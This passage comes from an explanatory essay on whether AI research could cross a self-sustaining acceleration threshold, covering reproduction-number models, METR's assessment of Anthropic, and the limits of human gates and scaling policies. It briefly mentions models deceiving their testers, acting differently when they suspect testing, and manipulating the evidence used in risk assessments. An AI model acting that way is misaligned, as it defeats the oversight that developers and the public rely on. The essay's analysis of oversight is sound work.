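Howe trained 30 two-layer models with different seeds. The simpler component reached a set level about 975 training steps before copying appeared, a lead of around 15 per cent of the training. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new models without changing it. Copying appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten wider models whose training text contained less repetition, and in nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language.

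In these models, an internal measurement predicted the timing of the jump well, but other signals were much less useful. Training loss predicted the jump only about 50 steps in advance, and the slight early improvement in copying did not help predict when it would come.

Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails. In a language where looking at the previous word helped with other predictions, the alarm went off in all ten models that had no way to learn copying. Also requiring a small rise in copying removed those ten false alarms, although a method with a true false-alarm rate of one in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of raising none in ten. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump, so a forecast based on a fixed lead of 975 steps would have been badly wrong. But the alarm usually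 came about 84 per cent of the way to the jump, and forecasts based on that proportion were right for all five new models.

These are good results, but only for small models and one well-understood ability. A developer worried about cyberattacks would first have to find which internal component forms before a model becomes able to carry them out, and then check that the component does not form for other reasons.

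In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found a method that is more like putting a neutron source beside a tank. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear in weaker models than usual, and measured how this shift depended on the amount of extra training. According to Barez and colleagues, the method predicts from small models alone whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Using it doesn't require knowing a circuit, but someone still has to choose the task.

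Forecasting rare bad behaviour in an existing model is a different problem. Barez and colleagues describe a method that measures how likely the model is to respond harmfully to each query in a small sample, then uses the highest of these probabilities to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. This works because the same process produces both the common and the rare results, as with small and large earthquakes. The method would not reveal an ability that only the next model will have.

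### Humans and chimpanzees

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use biology to argue that general intelligence has a threshold. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts and differ mainly in size, with ours three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to adding a little uranium and raising k, the neutron multiplication factor, past one. They think AI will probably cross a threshold too.

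They admit that nobody knows where the threshold is. Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research. The argument therefore lacks the measurable quantity and critical value that made Szilard's theory of the chain reaction so useful. It gives some reason to believe a threshold exists, but almost none to think it is near or far. Even the larger model may be beyond the range of current forecasts. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training text, so a model three or four times larger, trained on proportionally more text, needs about 9 to 16 times the compute, while Snell and colleagues' method can forecast only up to four times the compute.

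Yudkowsky and Soares also write that thresholds matter little to their main case, which requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people. They see a possible threshold as a reason to act sooner. Clara Collier, who reviewed their book, disagrees in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to that review. Collier argues that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first AI with general intelligence and earlier systems. Both views can be partly right. Gradual improvement could still end in disaster, but it would give people a series of weaker systems to learn from. A break of some kind therefore matters much more to the claim that no smaller event would foreshadow the disaster than to the claim that disaster will happen.

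Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the chimpanzee argument in 2018. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or building up a culture, so simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities could go unused for millions of years. Progress was sudden once conditions changed and the abilities became an advantage. AI developers, though, select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expected it to improve more continuously. AI Impacts' survey of technologies offers modest support, since it found no large jumps in the trends closest to a product's main purpose.

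The reply is weaker if culture has a threshold of its own. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability 0.9, the skill lasts ten generations on average, by the formula used earlier for neutron chains. At 0.95, it lasts twenty. Small gains in memory or teaching could therefore have large effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers may also overlook a simple improvement for years, and progress would be sudden when somebody found it.

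Christiano's reasoning also applies only to what developers are trying to improve. They train language models to predict text, and loss on that task falls smoothly, but abilities that nobody trained for directly sometimes appear suddenly. A model could therefore become steadily more useful and still gain, with little warning, an ability no developer wanted, such as deceiving its testers.

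## Estimating whether AI-assisted AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that AI might have a threshold but doesn't identify anything to measure. AI research offers a more definite candidate. If better AI helps researchers build better AI, each improvement can cause others, as each neutron in a nuclear pile can release more neutrons. The quantity to measure is how many further improvements each one causes, and the critical value is one.

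### From uranium to software

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared this with Fermi's pile. An AI's self-improvement will soon stall if each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, but will keep going if each leads to 1.0006. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the question in economic terms, asking how much more ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

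Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2015 that the nuclear comparison can confuse two kinds of suddenness. A chain reaction in a pile takes off when each fission causes, on average, more than one other. The sudden arrival of nuclear weapons, which brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power at once, had a different cause: splitting nuclei releases far more energy than burning chemicals. Ordinary explosives also react in a rapid, self-feeding way, yet they improved slowly for centuries. The jump in 1945 is therefore poor evidence that a feedback loop in AI research would produce a jump in what AI can do.

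Another objection is that AI research combines two variables that are separate in a pile. In a pile, the fuel and its arrangement determine how well neutrons multiply. Adding a few neutrons hardly changes k, so physicists can use them to test the pile. In AI research, capability grows and also helps determine its own growth. Each gain can raise the reproduction number by making AI more useful to researchers, or lower it by using up easy discoveries. There can still be a critical value, but we can't assume that the reproduction number stays fixed while AI improves.

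### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows for such changes. Burtsev's system is the whole research operation, including the people in it, and its reproduction number is

R = recursive gain × share that survives ÷ rate of hardening

The recursive gain is how much a small rise in AI capability could increase the productivity of later research. Some of this gain does not reach the next model, because people have to check the AI's ideas, run experiments and build the results into training. Hardening is how much harder the same rise makes further progress.

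Suppose one step up in capability could raise research productivity by 8 per cent, half of that gain survives, and the step makes further progress 5 per cent harder. R is then 0.08 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 0.8, so the effect of any extra improvement fades over successive models. If faster testing raises the surviving share to 75 per cent, R becomes 1.2 and the effect compounds, even though the models are no more capable than before. R therefore need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability, and a company that watches only for a certain test score could miss the change.

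A system can also pass one long before anyone sees an acceleration. Let v be the speed of progress, σ the rate of hardening, and τ the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. A small lead over the expected course changes as e^(λt), where

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

The growth rate λ is zero at R = 1 and rises smoothly as R increases. The table uses vσ = 0.5 per year and τ = 0.5 years. The last column gives the limit as research becomes extremely fast, when a lead grows by a factor of R in each cycle.

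| R | Time for a small lead to double | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 3.8 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 2 years | 6 months |

Nobody could distinguish a lead that doubles every 18 years from ordinary fluctuations in research. The delay slows growth here much as delayed neutrons slowed it in Fermi's pile.

Fast progress does not prove that R has passed 1, either. More staff and more chips raise v, but in Burtsev's basic model this leaves R unchanged because a higher v strengthens the feedback and the hardening equally. A well-funded laboratory with an R of 0.7 could stay ahead of a less well-funded one with an R of 1.2 for years.

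Burtsev assumes that each general approach to building AI has a limit, and that progress becomes ever harder as capability nears it. Eventually the growing difficulty outweighs the gain, R falls below one, and amplification ends. A new approach could move the limit further out and raise R immediately, starting another episode. R might then pass one without a gradual rise that anyone could measure.

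Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, placing artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. The peak values of R below follow from the paper's formula.

| Scenario | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| Weakly supercritical | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
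| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys, but had no data for setting the strength of the feedback or the shape of the limit. The weakly supercritical scenario nearly halves the time to AGI, even though R exceeds one only slightly and briefly. Feedback can have a large effect while R is still below one, and little changes when R crosses it.

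Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would alone, as uranium vessels can when they stand too close to each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools or departing staff. The pair then has an R of 1.1, which a study of a single laboratory could miss.

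### The condition in economic terms

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of these three to exceed one:

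1. the long-run response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, where efficiency means getting the same capability from less training compute
2. the response of research effort to AI capability
3. the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

Apart from Burtsev's delay, the two conditions are the same: progress must speed up as capability rises. Good's explosion may not follow even if AI takes over all the research, because discoveries may get harder faster than the AI gets better at making them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a steady rate of progress has required ever more research.

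To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the first elasticity at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third elasticity, they find that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that an equal proportional gain in efficiency has the same effect.

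The loop breaks even if those 6.5 points let researchers multiply efficiency by e again. If the first elasticity is one, research effort must also grow by a factor of e, so each point must increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, on a logarithmic scale.

Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, nobody had firm evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. That is ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent, per point, which makes the product of the elasticities about 0.56. For the product to reach one over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be e^(16/6.5), or roughly twelvefold.

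Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop seems to have been well below the threshold over that period. But they also expect the effect of each point to be rising, which an average does not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold uplift, the recent figure would be about 17 per cent a point, above the threshold.

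### The weakest inputs

The effect of AI on research effort is the least certain of the three elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, because studies of uplift don't compare models a known number of points apart. The fourfold figure comes from a survey that Anthropic published alongside a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The figure also covers only people's work, while research effort includes the computing power needed to test ideas.

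Self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring output. A survey by METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, separated speed from value because people may work faster partly by taking on jobs that AI does quickly but that were hardly worth doing. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of estimating one's own speed-up.

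Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift of more than twofold for individual researchers, though some colleagues disagree. When code takes less effort to write, a team can test many more ideas, but the additional ideas may be worse than the ones it would have tested anyway.

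The first elasticity is also uncertain. Estimates of the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency run from 1.5-fold, for the main training stage of small models, to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Outsiders also don't know how companies divide their research spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is achieving less than the calibration assumes. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

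| Change to the calibration | Product of the elasticities |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| Research inputs grow tenfold a year, not threefold | 0.27 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms are as useful as more computing power. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so a company that stopped adding chips might also make smaller algorithmic gains. However, the calibration leaves out a slower loop that would help sustain acceleration, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips.

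Even if the product is above one, the acceleration might be brief. If training has two parts that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, making that part free would halve the total cost, and further progress would depend on the other part. The acceleration might also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of its own optimisation, and slowly at everything else.

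### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, where Cunningham works, has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

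The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index scores | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
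| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

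Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers move faster. METR's table of what it could not discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

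### Disputes over the doubled pace

A doubled pace could mean that AI is speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
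2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing uplift. By now it may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold uplift, which fits Cotra's estimate. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Some of Cotra's METR colleagues worked on the assessment, but Cotra did not see the unredacted version.

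Comparing these figures with the twelvefold uplift in the earlier calibration does not show that AI has reached the threshold, because that calibration concerned total research effort. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times as much labour with the same computing power raises total effort only about threefold. The staff who report twelvefold gains are also using newer models, which probably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

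The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a sceptical reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Scores for Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. If AI had caused a second speed-up across the industry, the best scores should now be rising at four times the original rate, but they aren't. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

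METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a better way of training can speed up progress without faster growth in computing power. The only argument against it is METR's judgement that AI is what keeps the pace high now. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust METR.

Others have questioned whether the trend shows a lasting change in pace or a single jump when Mythos appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the scores for public models alone. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted both a jump and a steeper slope to the same chart and got slopes of 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. The commenter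 says hiring, noise and the way people build benchmarks could also explain the trend, but thinks the pace has probably doubled recently.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, because it is already better at the work than Davidson had thought. The assessment is only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with computing power held fixed. A large rise in labour has already sped up research, which counts against the view that a shortage of experiments stops extra labour from helping much, but such a shortage could still limit progress later.

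### The strength of the loop at a doubled pace

We can use Cunningham and colleagues' equations to see how strong the loop must be to double the pace. Let L be the product of the three elasticities, and suppose that staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates. Once the pace has settled,

pace = pace without AI's help + L × pace

so the pace is 1/(1 − L) times what it would have been without AI's help, just as a subcritical tank multiplies the neutrons from a source. If AI contributed almost nothing before October 2025 and caused the whole rise since, METR's figures imply these strengths:

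| Pace compared with the earlier period | Strength of the loop, L |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 1.4 times | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |

All of these values are below one, and a doubled pace gives a figure close to the 0.56 from the survey of engineers. But the formula holds only after the pace has settled. If L were already above one, the pace would also reach double its old level as it kept rising. The experimenters at Hanford in 1951 had the same problem when they read their counter too soon after moving the rod.

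METR's assessment therefore neither shows nor rules out that AI research has crossed the threshold in either model. Anthropic's own policy limit is reached when AI doubles the pace, which can happen at a company with L at 0.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold, but that is not evidence that L exceeds one either.

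Tracking the pace for longer would help show whether L is above one. While staff and computing power grow at their usual rates, the pace should level off if L is steady and below one, and keep climbing if L is above one. Analysts would have to subtract the effect of any faster growth in those inputs, and they would need benchmarks that the best models are not close to mastering. The best models are already close to mastering Anthropic's benchmarks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

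A company could get an answer sooner from a response measurement. It could randomly assign research teams one of two models five points apart on the index, then compare how much each team improves the training of a test model. Under the calibration above, L is at least one if the better model has the same effect as multiplying a team's research effort by e^(5/6.5), or about 2.2. A difference that large could be detected without a huge trial, though teams would need enough time to show which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest varying teams' labour and computing power to find out when a shortage of experiments begins to limit research.

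Burtsev's model also requires measuring how many of the improvements that AI proposes end up in the next model, how long they take to get there, and how much they help other companies. The last measurement requires data from several competitors, but the company itself is the natural source for the first two. Anthropic redacted some information of the kind that Cunningham and colleagues lacked, so it may already be able to estimate L much more closely than anyone outside can.

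## Whether human decisions between training runs change the case

The best argument for treating AI differently from the other hazards is that a company that measured the strength of its research loop could act on the result. Heat already in the ocean will keep affecting the Atlantic circulation whatever governments decide next year, but a large AI model exists only because a company chose to train it. Staff can test each model before they train the next, and stop if the results alarm them.

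A *human gate* is a point where people must make a decision before a process can continue. AI development has many gates, so developers could in principle approach a threshold as carefully as Fermi's group did and stop short of it. Developers do sometimes stop, and OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

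### What makes a gate work

Other hazards had human gates too. The workers at Tokaimura chose to pour each of the seven batches, and the Canadian government set a cod quota every year. Their failures suggest four conditions for a gate to help:

1. Someone measures the distance to the threshold, which nobody at Tokaimura did.
2. Each step is smaller than the remaining margin. Otherwise the decision to stop comes too late.
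3. Someone has the authority to stop.
4. That person is willing to stop when it is expensive. Closing the cod fishery eliminated about 30,000 jobs, a cost that any minister would hesitate to impose on uncertain evidence.

Having many gates protects people less than it seems to. If five gates each had an independent, even chance of catching a problem, all five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If they all relied on the same instrument, and it failed half the time, they would miss the problem half the time, just as a single gate would. The pours at Tokaimura shared a weakness in this way, because workers made every one without a neutron counter.

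People deciding whether to go ahead with the next training run can also be wrong about which safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the company had not applied its bioweapon filters to the contractor chats and had not noticed.

### Steps that outgrow the margin

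Testers can no longer say with confidence how capable the best models are. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic had supplied a little extra evidence. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Even an accurate test of ability would not measure the reproduction number of AI research.

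Anthropic's early policy addressed the size of steps by calling for a sixfold buffer between the models the company tested and the next limit. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because nobody knew how to calculate the right buffer. It still planned a full assessment whenever *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements.

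A schedule that was safe at one pace of progress can be unsafe at another. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. If the rate of progress doubled, it would grow 81-fold a year.

| | Normal pace | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Time to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
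| Growth in six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

A sixfold buffer covers six months of growth at the normal pace but not at the doubled pace.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. The latest report may therefore be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. If the company's pace of progress doubled, it would make what used to be 14 months' worth of progress in that time. To narrow the gap, Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but the model may be helping to build its successor during those 30 days.

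### What delay buys

Human approval between training runs takes time even if it is always given. In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, a small lead grows by a factor of R each time an improvement leads to better research. If that cycle takes τ, the growth rate is ln(R)/τ and the lead doubles in τ × ln(2)/ln(R). With R at 1.5, doubling takes about 1.7 cycles.

| Length of cycle | Time for a lead to double | Growth of the lead in a year |
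|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21 months | 1.5-fold |
| 6 months | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| 3 months | 5 months | 5-fold |
| 5 weeks | 2 months | about 68-fold |

These are the fastest possible rates. In the slower case earlier, where a lead doubled in 3.8 years, shortening the cycle from six months to five weeks only reduces the doubling time to 3 years. Cycle length matters most when research is already fast, which is also when people have the least time to decide.

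Delay slows the growth without stopping it, much as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. R is 1.5 in every row of the table. To lower R, the people who decide between training runs have to reject some improvements.

Rejecting improvements is enough to stop the growth only if a large enough share of the loop needs human approval. Suppose R is 1.5, and improvements that need a person's approval contribute 0.6 of that. If people refuse them all, R falls to 0.9 and any lead fades. If those improvements contribute only 0.4, R falls only to 1.1 and the lead keeps growing. Similarly, delayed neutrons no longer restrain a reactor once k is too far above one.

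A company has a strong reason to automate its gates. If a 26-week cycle includes 21 weeks of waiting for people, automating their work shortens the cycle to five weeks. Automation may also raise R, because Burtsev counts human review among the bottlenecks that can keep improvements from reaching the next model. The presence of staff does not prove that a gate exists, because people may remain involved without slowing the cycle if they check and approve the AI's work efficiently.

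Anthropic warns in its policy that by the time AI dramatically accelerates research, AI systems may also be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The people deciding whether to continue training would then rely on analysis from the systems they were judging.

### Anthropic's limit

Anthropic has set a policy limit for AI-accelerated research and says that it has met it. Under the July 2026 policy, the company can reach the limit in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

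- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

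The last part brings the limit closer to a real threshold, because a loop strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace but not to keep it rising. In July Anthropic also excluded the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. It said the limit was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admitted that this had been hard to define in practice.

Until February 2026 the company also had a lower limit: a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this limit, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it replaced both of its AI research limits with one at the higher level. If a model had reached the lower limit, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had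 reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic had a broader reason for rewriting the policy, but a limit is a weak safeguard if the company can change it just as it becomes hard to show that a model is below it.

METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the danger from automated research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. The report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a no.

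The next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, because models had mastered its best tests. The public and private versions also differed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, although it thought a true figure above two was plausible.

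METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its limit. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. METR's later estimate from index scores had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which was too wide to show whether Anthropic's acceleration was above or below two.

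Anthropic's account changed again as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of its prospectus:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently meet" its limit |
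| 10 November | It had met the limit, judging by its overall pace and what it expected from future models |

Between the second and third versions, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the limit. In its narrower final wording, the company says its decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the limit, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company.

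Declaring the limit met on the basis of a forecast is sensible, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

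### The duties that followed

Meeting the limit did not oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Its policy sets out these plans instead:

- ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers, which it had already begun by April
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models
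- systematic checks of its models' behaviour, including attempts to fool the checks
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes
- risk reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert.

In the November prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the limit and would report further. The planned logs could improve the measurements that a later decision to stop would depend on. But using AI to read the logs creates the problem Anthropic described, unless people can verify the AI's reports.

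If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the limit, the policy requires delays in some circumstances, depending on what other companies are doing.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are as good |
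| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in the most dangerous kind of race, when competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table does not cover, but it has not promised to pause.

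Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that competitors already create. Somebody clearly has the authority to stop, but the evidence that Anthropic can measure how close it is to a real threshold, or would stop in time, is much weaker.

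### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risks acceptable. The commitment always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the exception to allow weaker precautions if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's limits without equivalent protection.

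Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the commitment. The first was that the total danger depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The second reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that a company has an incentive not to admit reaching a limit if that limit triggers an expensive pause.

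The second reason applies to every kind of gate. A fisheries minister who must close a fishery when the stock falls below a limit has a reason to prefer a high estimate of the stock. Anthropic announced that it had met its limit less than nine months after dropping the pause commitment, which fits the argument. But it was also preparing a prospectus, which has to warn investors about risks, so we can't tell which incentive mattered more.

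Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, though it had been easy to see them as "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression, and that some people now trust its promises less. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the risk reports. They add that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

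On balance, though, Williams and Freund, who already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, think honesty about the constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The risk reports have also won over at least one sceptic, Mowshowitz, who in *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing a lot of alarming information that it did not have to reveal. These disclosures make outside criticism easier, but critics still cannot stop a training run.

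### Competitors and copied models

One refusal is enough to stop a project that has to pass five independent checks within one company, but if five companies can each build a dangerous model, all five must refuse. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of stopping in time, independently of the others, the chance that all five stop is about 59 per cent.

Competition also makes each refusal less likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will not slow down alone. On that reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Stopping at the gate would then mean giving up the plan it presented to investors.

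A pause by one company can still help in some cases. In the earlier example, two laboratories with an R of 0.7 each had a joint R of 1.1 because they learned from each other. If one stopped its research, the other would be left with an R of 0.7 and would continue to make progress, but its gains would no longer compound. If the second laboratory had an R of 1.2 from its own work, a pause by the first would not stop the compounding. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone therefore depends partly on how much its competitors learn from it, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

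Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, means the developer can no longer prevent further training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and train the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. If testers later found that the model could sustain its own improvement with a little more training, the developer could stop its own work but not anyone else's.
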